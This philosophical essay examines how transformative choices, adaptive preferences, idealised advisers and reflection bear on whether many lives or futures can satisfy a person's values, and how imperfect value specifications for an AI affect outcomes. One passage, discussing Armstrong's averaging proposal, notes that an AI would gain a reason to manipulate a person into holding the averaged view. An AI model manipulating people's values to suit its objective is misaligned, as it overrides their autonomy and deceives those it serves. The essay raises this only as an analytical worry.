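Suppose she approves of any life she rates at 8 or more. Her later self in Oxford would approve only of the philosopher's life, and her later self in Sweden only of the fiddler's. But if each later self judges only the life she leads, both lives pass. If ten careers each changed her in this way, all ten would pass, even though no version of her would approve of more than one.

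Each later self has a complete ranking, so this isn't incomparability. Her present self could break the tie, but she may have little basis for choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it and changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is a standard example.

Law and policy often aim to make people better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard gives no unique answer about transformative choices, since people might be happy either way. They think other measures of welfare may provide an answer, despite serious doubts about whether the resulting lives can be compared.

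*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a critic of Sunstein who discusses a patient called Thomas. Thomas will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him, so any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off by his own judgement. The critic thinks it is a mistake to say that the nudge changes Thomas's preferences. Whether or not it does, the doctor can't use Thomas's later happiness to decide which way to nudge him.

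Counting only the ratings she will actually have doesn't help. The philosopher's life would then be best for her if she went to Oxford, and the fiddler's if she went to Sweden, so she would have to predict her choice before she could work out which choice was right. As Bykvist points out, someone who already believes she will go to Oxford has nothing left to deliberate about.

### Lives that people regret

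Bykvist's other main example is a person considering marriage. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will have more relaxed standards and wish she were married.

| Who is judging | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her later self if she marries | 6 | 9 |
| Her later self if she stays single | 9 | 6 |

If approving of a life means preferring it to the alternative, she will approve of neither. If it means finding the life good enough, and 6 is good enough for her, she will approve of either. Her regret shows only that she would have preferred something else.

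Bykvist proposes asking each later self only about the life she is leading, and comparing the answers. In the first table we compare 9 with 9, and in the second 6 with 6, so the lives in each pair are equally good for her.

This can mean overruling a preference that all her later selves share. In one of his cases, positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent:

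| Who is judging | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her later self in life A | 0 | −2 |
| Her later self in life B | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she will prefer A to B. But she would be indifferent to her own life in A and glad of it in B, so Bykvist concludes that B is better for her. He also gives a case in which she would be indifferent between two lives whichever she led, but would rate both at −20 if she led one and at 20 if she led the other. Her preferences between the lives would not reflect this large difference in how she felt about living them.

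His method assumes that a 9 in Oxford means the same as a 9 in Sweden. He replies that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. We could also measure each self's ratings relative to something that self neither favours nor dislikes.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew treats the decision to become a parent as one he makes on behalf of his past, present and future selves, and he says that the value of an outcome should combine how they all value it. Suppose the philosopher now rates the Oxford life at 8 and the Swedish life at 5. If we leave out her past selves and count her present and later selves equally, Oxford scores 8.5 and Sweden 7. Oxford is then better, although both lives may still be good enough.

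### Approval that comes from manipulation or resignation

If only a person's later opinion counts, anyone who controls what she becomes can also control whether she approves. For example, if a drug made people rate whatever life they had at 10 out of 10, someone who now rates a drugged life at 0 would rate it at 10 after taking the drug.

Bykvist's method would give the drugged life a score of 10, but he assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic. That assumption rules out the drugged life regardless of her approval. If we average her present and later ratings, the drugged life beats an ordinary life that both selves rate at 8 whenever the later self gets more than 80% of the weight. A 22-year-old who counted every remaining year of her life equally would give her later selves much more than 80%.

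In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong imagines someone breeding a race of people to be slaves. They want slavery very strongly but don't particularly enjoy it. He says our intuitions about this case conflict because real slavery almost always involves coercion, and what people want doesn't usually differ so much from what they enjoy. These people also never had any other values for the breeder to override. The drug is an easier case because the person who takes it had values of her own before taking it, and the drugged life doesn't satisfy them.

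Approval can also mislead when nobody has tried to produce it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when they shift to fit what a person can get, without her intending it. Suppose a clarinettist rates a life in music at 9 and her office job at 4, and every orchestra turns her down. A year later she rates music at 3 and the job still at 4. She now prefers the life she has, but only because she thinks less of the one she couldn't get.

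Bykvist's method handles this case well, because her rating of the job hasn't changed. If the rating had risen to 8, the method would count that as an improvement, whether she had come to enjoy the work or had just stopped hoping for anything else.

Elster suggested a way to tell these apart. A resigned preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available, while a preference based on experience of both lives usually doesn't. The test isn't conclusive, because after twenty years a resigned person may turn down a real offer. Elster also distinguished resignation from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, which the Stoics recommended. Adaptation also isn't always a loss. Someone who goes deaf may learn a sign language, make friends through it, and come to value a kind of life she had known nothing about.

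### The informed adviser

Because a person may be ignorant now and biased later, many philosophers appeal to an idealised judge. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. If she reached for a glass of bleach because she thought it was water, this informed self would advise her not to drink it.

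An article co-written by crazy88, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, explains why the informed self has to be an adviser. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows the time, so she doesn't want to look it up, but she would still advise her uninformed self to.

As Norlin (1995) summarises such theories, the adviser must fully understand, in imagination as well as intellect, the various ways the person's life might go. In 1994, David Sobel raised four objections to the idea that anyone could do this and still give one coherent set of advice.

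His first objection is that there would be too many advisers. A person's outlook changes as she ages, so her informed self at 20 may disagree with her informed self at 60. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one, and combining their advice requires a way to trade one outlook off against another.

Two more objections concern how the adviser learns about each life. Sobel thought that some lives have to be lived to be judged, and that living one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. A nun who remembers being a soldier and a banker doesn't experience the convent as a nun who has known no other life would. The adviser might therefore have to forget each life before she starts the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a devout life, from an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very different from living it. He also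 thought the process might drive the adviser insane.

Finally, the adviser might be so used to perfection that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead. We might likewise think that we would be better off dead after an accident that caused severe mental damage, even if our lives would still be worth living.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem. Rosati considers choices such as a religious or a secular life, and asks how we can compare the loves and hates we would have as "the different persons we would become". According to Norlin, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has changed enough to understand every life may no longer care about the same things.

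Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, a person may value a friendship partly because she has time for only a few close friends. An idealised adviser who remembered a thousand lifetimes of friendship might find it hard to see why this one mattered.

One possible reply is to accept many advisers and let them negotiate. crazy88 and a co-author describe a parliament of simulated versions of the person, each developed from a different starting time or along a different path. The members vote and trade, and none has to forget anything. The article presents this as a way to find out roughly what someone values, which is less ambitious than defining it. But no member will have lived every life, and if most paths drive the person insane, choosing members at random could give the insane ones a majority.

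We could also accept an adviser who is less than perfect. To warn someone about the bleach, her adviser only needs to know what is in the glass. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim.

But more information often won't make her possible selves agree. Bykvist considers telling a single man that he wouldn't favour being married if he were married. This will change the man's mind if he wants to be married only if he would go on wanting it, but he may want it regardless if he believes marriage is sacred. Someone who wants to be honest may likewise want this even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. We could guarantee agreement by defining the ideal self as someone who cares only about what is objectively worthwhile, but then her approval would add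 nothing, because the objective worth of the life would settle the question.

### Why reflection can end in more than one place

People can also reach different conclusions from the same information. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that the order in which someone learns things can affect the preferences she forms. His example in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* is a person who has never thought about liposuction. She will be against it if the first description she hears begins "lazy people can cheat by", but in favour if it begins "efficient people can optimise by".

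Armstrong wanted an AI to predict such opinions without planting them. It would consider only futures in which the person forms her view without undue influence from the AI, and would average the importance she gives the issue across those futures. He said that defining these futures was vital and still had to be done.

Averaging creates a further problem. Suppose that in half of these futures she cares strongly about avoiding liposuction, and in the other half she doesn't care at all. The average then matches her values in none of these futures. She may also want her own values to match the ones the AI acts on, which would give the AI a reason to manipulate her into holding the average view.

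A simple model shows how a small initial difference can grow. For Raz's chooser, law again scores 80 for security and 40 for beauty, music scores 40 for security and 80 for beauty, and the routine job scores 50 for both. She begins by giving each value a weight of 50%. Whenever she reflects, her current view affects which evidence she notices. If security has more than half the weight, its weight moves halfway towards 80%, and if it has less than half, halfway towards 20%.

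Suppose the first argument she hears favours security and raises its weight to 52%. Further reflection takes it to 66%, then 73%, and eventually close to 80%. If she first hears an equally strong argument for beauty, the weight on security falls to 48%, then 34%, then 27%, and ends up near 20%. In either case she can hear the other argument later, but by then a two-point shift is too small to reverse the direction of change.

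If she gives security a weight of 80%, law scores 72, the routine job 50 and music 48, so she thinks a life in music would be worse than the routine job. If she gives it 20%, the scores for law and music are reversed, and she thinks a life in law would be worse than the routine job. She knows the same arguments in both cases, and more reflection would only confirm whichever view she already has.

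Asking her whether she trusts how she reached her view won't settle the question, because she will think reflection led her to the right answer wherever she ends up. A brainwashed person may be just as grateful for her brainwashing. We could ask her to choose a method of reflection in advance, but she might choose badly or be undecided between several methods. If we say her idealised self should choose the method, we already need to know how to idealise her.

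In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong is wary of ending the revision of a person's values as soon as she approves of the result, because she could move arbitrarily far from her original values before then. Very simple values also pass this test easily, so using it may encourage people to discard much of what they care about. He wants the result to stay close to her starting preferences, but he doesn't treat those preferences as final, since some of them may depend on false beliefs.

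A person can still rule out some options when reflection could lead her to several different views. In the model, the routine job isn't the best option under either view she could reach, so she can reject it without knowing which one she will reach. She can't use the same reasoning to choose between law and music.

### What choice-blindness experiments show

Psychologists have tested whether people notice when they are defending something they didn't choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph she had rejected, and asked her to explain her choice. Participants noticed at the time on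 only 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when counting those who later said they had noticed something. Some justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

We can estimate how much evidence accepting a photograph gives that a person chose it. Suppose people always accept a photograph they chose. In the experiment, they also accepted at least 74% of those they hadn't chosen. If an observer initially thought a photograph was equally likely to be the one the person chose or the wrong one, learning only that the person accepted it should make the observer at most 57% confident that the person chose it.

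Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate how much they agreed with moral statements. A trick page then reversed the wording of two statements, so that the ratings expressed the opposite opinions. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

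These results show that people can give sincere and fluent reasons for an outcome that doesn't match what they originally wanted. They don't show that people have no stable values. Choosing a photograph had few consequences, and the participants had little reason to suspect a trick. In the moral survey, some may have trusted the page more than their memories, and 31% noticed both changes. The experiments also tested approval within minutes of a choice, while someone in the wrong career has years to notice.

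### When approval is good evidence

A person's approval is evidence that an outcome satisfies her values only if she would be less likely to approve of an outcome that didn't. Suppose she has a 90% chance of approving of a life that satisfies her values and a 30% chance of approving of one that doesn't. If both kinds of life are equally likely, her approval of a life raises the chance that it satisfies her values from 50% to 75%. With the drug, she would approve in either case, so her approval leaves the chance at 50%.

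Approval is stronger evidence when a person's present and later selves agree, because someone who tampers with her later values can't change what she said beforehand. But we shouldn't always require this agreement. A teenager who finds chamber music boring may love it at 40, and that change doesn't show that anyone has manipulated her.

In such cases it matters whether she accepts the process that changed her. If someone explains in advance how a career is likely to affect her, and she agrees to it, her later approval counts for more. It counts for more still if she stands by the change after learning how it came about. In the liposuction case, we could give her both descriptions and check whether her view depends on which she heard first.

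She also has to be free to object. If she could lose her job or home by complaining, she may say she approves regardless of what she thinks. Being able to leave matters too, because with a real alternative she might discover that she was only resigned to her life.

More than one life can meet all these conditions. If the philosopher would be content today with either Oxford or Sweden, and would still be content in either place after learning how it had changed her, she has good evidence that both lives would satisfy her values. If she now rates the fiddler's life at 2 and would later rate it at 9, her later approval is weaker evidence. We would have to look at what happened to her in between to decide whether she would have discovered or lost something.

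## Are the futures that satisfy human values a large or a small target?

Several very different lives can satisfy one person's values, but some writers on humanity's long-run future think that only a tiny share of possible futures would come close to the best.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reflect human morals in detail. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He concluded that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless.

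*On the fragility of values* considers a powerful agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, and argues that values are fragile only while someone is defining them, and fairly robust afterwards. Suppose an AI maximises $U + W$, where $U$ is a complete account of human values and $W$ is something irrelevant that can vary by at most one unit. The AI will never give up more than one unit of $U$, because $W$ can't make up for a larger loss. If losing one unit of $U$ matters little, the result is good however strange $W$ is. This guarantee doesn't hold if $U$ leaves out a value, though one reader replied that the missing value may still survive as a by-product, just as people today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to.

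The shape of the set of possible outcomes matters too. In an example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the possible outcomes form a rhombus on a graph of two attributes that people value. An AI that trades off the attributes at the wrong rate chooses the corner that people like least. But if the outcomes form a quarter circle, and the AI gives double weight to one attribute while people give double weight to the other, people still get 80% of the best available value.

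### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever outcome is best. Their scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future, meaning one as good as the future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future scores at least 0.5 and a near-best one at least 0.9.

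They call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if a wide range of futures do. For example, a view would be fussy if it implied that a mostly-great future had less than a 1% chance.

Their common-sense utopia is the natural candidate for an easy target. Its people are happy and free, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. On the view they call "easygoing liberalism", what matters most is that people get to live the lives they want, so abundance and freedom are more or less enough for a mostly-great future.

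Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that such a world could still contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants don't notice. If adding happy lives makes the world better, its population might be far too small. People might own digital minds that deserve freedom, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. A society might fill its world with beings who are blissful but achieve nothing, or who achieve a lot but feel too little joy. For many of these questions, every answer would be a catastrophe on some reasonable moral view.

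These examples show that no single future would satisfy every moral view, but they don't show that each view has a small target. An easygoing liberal who keeps her view after careful thought loses nothing by her own standards if a hedonist finds her utopia wasteful. The examples are more worrying for someone who is unsure which view is right, or who would change her mind if she thought longer about digital minds.

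### Do the parts of a good future multiply or add up?

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02.

In their model, each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value of a future is $(1/2)^5$, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is about 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile, which they use here as the best feasible future, is about 0.48. A future therefore needs a score of at least 0.24 to be mostly-great. The chance that the product exceeds $t$ is

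$$1 - t\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{(-\ln t)^k}{k!},$$

which is about 1.5% when $t$ is 0.24. If the best feasible future is instead at the 99.99th percentile, as in their formal definition, only about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great.

The table keeps the 99.9th percentile as the best and changes how the five scores combine.

| Value of a future | Best feasible value | Futures worth at least half of the best |
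|---|---|---|
| Product of the five scores | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.75 | 10% |
| Product, but the worst score on a factor only halves the total | 0.71 | 14% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average of the five scores | 0.87 | 69% |

The target is tiny if the factors multiply and large if they add up. When they multiply, the target also shrinks as the number of factors grows, from 17% of futures being mostly-great with two factors to only about 0.4% with ten. The factors may not be independent, since a society that gets one thing right may be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, 13% of futures are mostly-great even though the scores multiply.

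The product and its fifth root rank all futures in the same order, but the target is 27 times as large under the fifth root. As with the hours of music and painting, attitudes to gambles can distinguish the two measures. Take a future that scores 0.5 on every factor. Under the product, it has 6.5% of the best future's value, so a gamble with a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of extinction would be better. Under the fifth root, it has 58% of the best future's value, so the same gamble would be far worse. Someone could therefore agree with Moorhouse and MacAskill about how to rank futures and still think that the target is large.

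Their evidence for multiplication includes lives in which everything goes well except one thing, such as chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that such a life may be closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best lives. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that one very low score makes a life almost worthless. The third row of the table, in which one failure can remove at most half the value, fits the example at least as well. The target in that row is still fairly small, but it is about nine times as large as in the first row.

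### How value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have a more systematic argument, which sorts moral views by how the best achievable value grows with the resources available.

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even using all the galaxies isn't enough, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the uses of galaxies, but some spread in value seems likely.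 A mostly-great future would then require most resources to go to something close to the single most efficient use. On these views, the good futures would be rare and might also be very similar.

**Views with a limit on the value of the whole universe.** Suppose that total value is $1 - e^{-x/1000}$, where $x$ is the amount of good in the universe, and that alien civilisations already supply 1000 units. Humanity can add at most one more. If it adds half a unit, it adds 50.01% of the value it could have added. Although the curve eventually flattens, humanity's part of it is so short that it is almost straight, so these views are fussy for the same reason as linear ones.

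Some views **limit the difference humanity can make**. If the limit is low enough, a modest civilisation can get close to it, whatever aliens are doing. The size of the target then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. It can apply the limit to each separately, giving a value of $f(g) - f(b)$, or subtract the bad from the good first, giving $f(g-b)$. For example, let $f(x) = x/(1+x)$ and take one common-sense utopia around one star as the unit. There are about $10^{22}$ stars within reach.

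| Units of good | Units of bad | Value if counted separately | Value if counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1 | just under 0.50 | almost 1 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3 | 0.25 | almost 1 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{21}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{21} + 1$ | $10^{21}$ | almost 0 | 0.50 |

A view that counts goods and bads separately is hard to satisfy, because the value of the goods soon reaches its limit and more of them can't make up for anything bad. One bad star system among $10^{22}$ is enough to keep the future from being mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good, and in that case an even smaller amount of bad would be enough.

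Counting jointly is easygoing, and it is the only approach they examine that is. They think it has several serious costs:

- Its verdict can depend on a tiny change in the balance. In the last two rows, one extra star system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.
- It can rank one option above another even though the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This follows from looking only at humanity's contribution.
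- If there is a limit on how bad things can get, then in a very bad world it can favour an even gamble between vastly more suffering and enough good to cancel the existing suffering.
- If there is no such limit, it may favour extinction. In one of their illustrative tables the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. A chance of about 1 in 10,000 of that future would cancel out a near-certainty of the best one.

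These are good objections to a theory of what is best for the universe, but weaker ones to an account of what one person cares about. Someone may care about what becomes of humanity and not about how much good exists in galaxies nobody will ever see. Her preferences would then break a rule about the total value of the universe, but she isn't trying to maximise that total. The tiny change in the balance is harder for her to accept, because most people care a great deal how much suffering a future contains, whatever else it contains.

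A person who is unsure which view is right could average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally likely views on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly-great. But they think this method is mistaken because it treats the gap between extinction and the best future as the same size on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the linear view's influence by a similar factor, even though it meant more was at stake on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods give the linear view more influence, although they admit that such comparisons are very difficult.

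### Measuring a future against the best one

The same astronomical discovery raises a doubt about their thresholds. On a linear view, it also cut the common-sense utopia's share of the best feasible value to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though nothing about life in that utopia had changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a future could be wonderful in absolute terms and still fall far short of the best. So their conclusion is compatible with a huge range of wonderful futures, as long as "wonderful" refers to a fixed standard, such as everyone being happy and free. The shortfall may matter enormously to someone deciding how to use the next century's resources, but it matters much less to whether a future would satisfy her.

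Measuring value with gambles also gives easygoing people a reply. If a sure future is worth less than 0.6, a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than that future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems wrong for many futures that look wonderful. Someone who would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain, even after careful thought, values it above 0.6. Her refusal of the gamble is then part of the evidence about her values, so Moorhouse and MacAskill can't treat it as simply a measurement error.

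They answer first that she may refuse because she thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, not because she thinks the other prospect is better. We should therefore ask which prospect she would hope for if the decision weren't hers. Their second answer is that her refusal may conflict with her other beliefs, for instance that two happy planets are twice as good as one. If so, she has to give something up, but it isn't obvious that it should be the refusal.

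### Good for whom, and by what standard?

A future can satisfy a person's values without being the best future according to the correct morality, if there is one. Someone who mainly wants her family and their descendants to flourish could be completely satisfied with the common-sense utopia even if total utilitarianism were true. She might also hate the future that is best according to the correct morality, which might contain no humans.

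MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, offers a way to connect the two standards. A reader who doubts that there are objective moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. The target is then defined by her own values, but its size depends on where her reflection ends, which doesn't have to be a linear view. The argument that easygoing views are implausible is meant to persuade her, but she may find the implications it objects to easier to accept than a 60–40 gamble with extinction.

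Her own good might also be a small target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that if only pleasure makes a life go well, the best life for her might be one of continuous artificial bliss. She might reasonably refuse it. If her refusal counts, pleasure is not her only value, and her target is wider than the theory implied.

All of these arguments assume that any two futures are comparable. In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave it for further work. Suppose a person's values don't settle whether bliss or achievement matters more. A future full of bliss may then have no single score, because it is worth almost 1 by one acceptable value function and almost 0 by another. The same is true of a future full of achievement, with the scores reversed.

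Gaps like this can make the target larger or smaller, depending on the standard. If a future has to be mostly-great by every acceptable function, the gaps shrink the target. If one function is enough, they enlarge it, but perhaps not by much. For example, if two functions each rate 1.5% of futures as mostly-great, at most 3% are mostly-great by at least one of them. If a future only has to be maximal, many more may qualify, including some mediocre ones.

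A small target may also contain very different futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the target's size by how likely people are to hit it without trying, and even 1.5% of all possible futures is an enormous number. In the product model, these futures must all do fairly well on the same five factors, but they can differ in everything else, including their languages, arts, families and forms of government.

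### Hitting a small target

Forethought also argues that a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Natural selection also produced wings several times, even though it doesn't aim at anything.

Forethought doubts that most people will come to agree on what the best future is, though they might aim at it if they did. If there are objective moral facts, the truth may seem so strange that few people want to act on it. If there aren't, people have little reason to arrive at exactly the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

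Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way while the minority used the other galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups might also agree on a hybrid. For example, if some people care mainly about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create beings with plenty of both.

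Trade works best for people whose values are easy to satisfy. Two groups with different linear views both want nearly all the resources, and they probably want to use them in different and very specific ways, so a use that combines the two is unlikely to suit either group. Threats could also ruin the bargain, because one group might demand concessions by threatening to create things that another group hates. If people can prevent such threats, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones.

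These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He now puts it at 5–10%. This figure is an average over many possible futures, so it doesn't mean that a typical future is 5–10% as good as the best.

### Do people say they want as much as possible?

If people's wants have limits, a wide range of futures might satisfy them. Psychologists have tested whether wants have limits by asking people what they would choose if nothing stood in their way.

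Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* describes the options as eight lottery prizes with equal odds, so nobody had to accept a lower chance of winning in return for a bigger prize. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much as they could get. The top prize attracted almost 40% of people in Indonesia but under 20% in the UK, as Bain (2022) reported in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*

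Some economists replied that people's wants grow with their incomes, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on a large American survey from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno analysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and argued that the earlier conclusion relied on highly selective parts of it. The economists' objection resembles a point that Moorhouse and MacAskill make about utopias. A future may seem nearly ideal from a distance, but people who reached it might get used to it and see how much better things could be.

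In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and their second had 5,650 in 27 after excluding those who failed an attention check. The averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness.

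Two other questions had no upper limit on answers. The average ideal IQ in the first study was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29.3% wanted to live forever.

People from cultures strongly influenced by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism or Hinduism chose more moderate ideals for themselves. Their median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. Participants also chose ideal levels of qualities such as equality, freedom, creativity and safety from crime for their societies. These levels averaged about 72 out of 100 in the first study, with no reliable difference between the two groups of cultures.

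Newer work supports the idea that ideals vary between cultures. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data on ideal life satisfaction from 61 countries and concluded that people want the most happiness possible mainly in Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, over 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland put their ideal above "very happy", while 70% in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan put theirs below it.

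The answers depend a lot on the question. Germany and Japan are far apart in that research, but in the second study by Hornsey and colleagues their average ideals for the self were almost the same, at 72 and 71. There, 100 on the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so a person who wanted to grieve for her friends could reject it without wanting less of a good thing. The lifespan answers also varied between studies. In Peru, the median answer given eternal youth was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second.

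These surveys are evidence against the assumption that everyone wants as much as possible for herself. But they provide little evidence about linear moral views, which don't require anyone to want a longer life or more money of her own. Someone who would be content with $10 million and a 120-year life might still think a galaxy of happy people was better than a single planet of them. Forethought expects very rich people to run out of ways to spend money on themselves before they run out of other aims, which may or may not be altruistic.

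Stated ideals also show which outcome a person likes best, but not how quickly value falls as outcomes move away from it. Two people may both choose 120 years as their ideal lifespan. One may think 90 years would be nearly as good, while the other would prefer an even chance of 120 years or immediate death to a guaranteed 90. Their survey answers are the same, but only the first person has a wide range of lifespans that are close to the best.

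## Do many acceptable outcomes show that the values were badly specified?

A value specification is a statement of someone's values that is exact enough to rank or select outcomes. If a life in law and a life in music both satisfy it, a critic may suspect that it is incomplete.

Suppose two architects follow a client's description of the house she wants, and one designs a glass tower while the other designs a thatched cottage. If she cares which one she gets, her description left out something that matters to her. It may also have left the architects to decide how to weigh light against warmth, in which case their decision determines which house she gets. Armstrong's AI seems open to the same objection. With square-root returns, a programmer who gave a woman's preferences 30% of the weight and one who gave them 70% would produce very different lives for her, and each could say he had followed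 her values.

Some specifications do leave out what matters, but we can't identify them by counting acceptable outcomes. An instruction to build the largest house that fits on the plot allows only one design, and the owner may still hate it.

### What a specification settles

A single value function with several best outcomes has no gaps, because it ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal. Suppose a clarinettist cares only about how many hours she plays, and two orchestras offer the same number. Adding a rule to break the tie would give her a preference she doesn't have.

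A set of value functions settles fewer comparisons, but it can still settle many. Raz's chooser gives security between 40% and 60% of the weight, and her four options (law, slightly improved law, music and the routine job) make six pairs. Her range settles four of them, leaving open only how music compares with the two versions of law. A range from 20% to 80% would settle only that improved law is better than law. A range from 55% to 60% would settle all six pairs, with music ranked below both versions of law.

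The narrowest range isn't necessarily the best. If her values really leave everything from 40% to 60% open, the narrow range wrongly rules out music, while the wide one wrongly allows the routine job. Unanimity is also unreliable if the whole set of functions leaves out something she values. If none of them includes her health, they will all rank a slightly better-paid job higher even if it makes her ill.

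A specification is therefore bad if it accepts outcomes the person would reject, and it can also be bad for rejecting outcomes she would accept. It can also fail because its author lacks the evidence to tell a good candidate from a bad one.

### The cost of a slightly wrong value function

Let $v$ be a person's true value function and $w$ the version that someone has written down. Suppose the written version is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, so that $|w(x) - v(x)| \le \epsilon$ for every available outcome $x$. An AI picks the outcome $x_w$ that scores highest on $w$, although the best outcome is really $x^*$. Then

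$$v(x_w) \ge w(x_w) - \epsilon \ge w(x^*) - \epsilon \ge v(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because $x_w$ has the highest written score. So the person loses at most $2\epsilon$.

This limit doesn't depend on how different the two outcomes are. Suppose a life in music is worth 100 to someone and a life in law 99, and the written function is accurate to within one point. It may score music at 99.2 and law at 99.8. The AI then chooses law, and she has a very different life, but she loses only one point. This gives the two programmers a good defence. Their functions may select lives with nothing in common, but if each function stays within $\epsilon$ of her own, she loses at most $2\epsilon$ with either.

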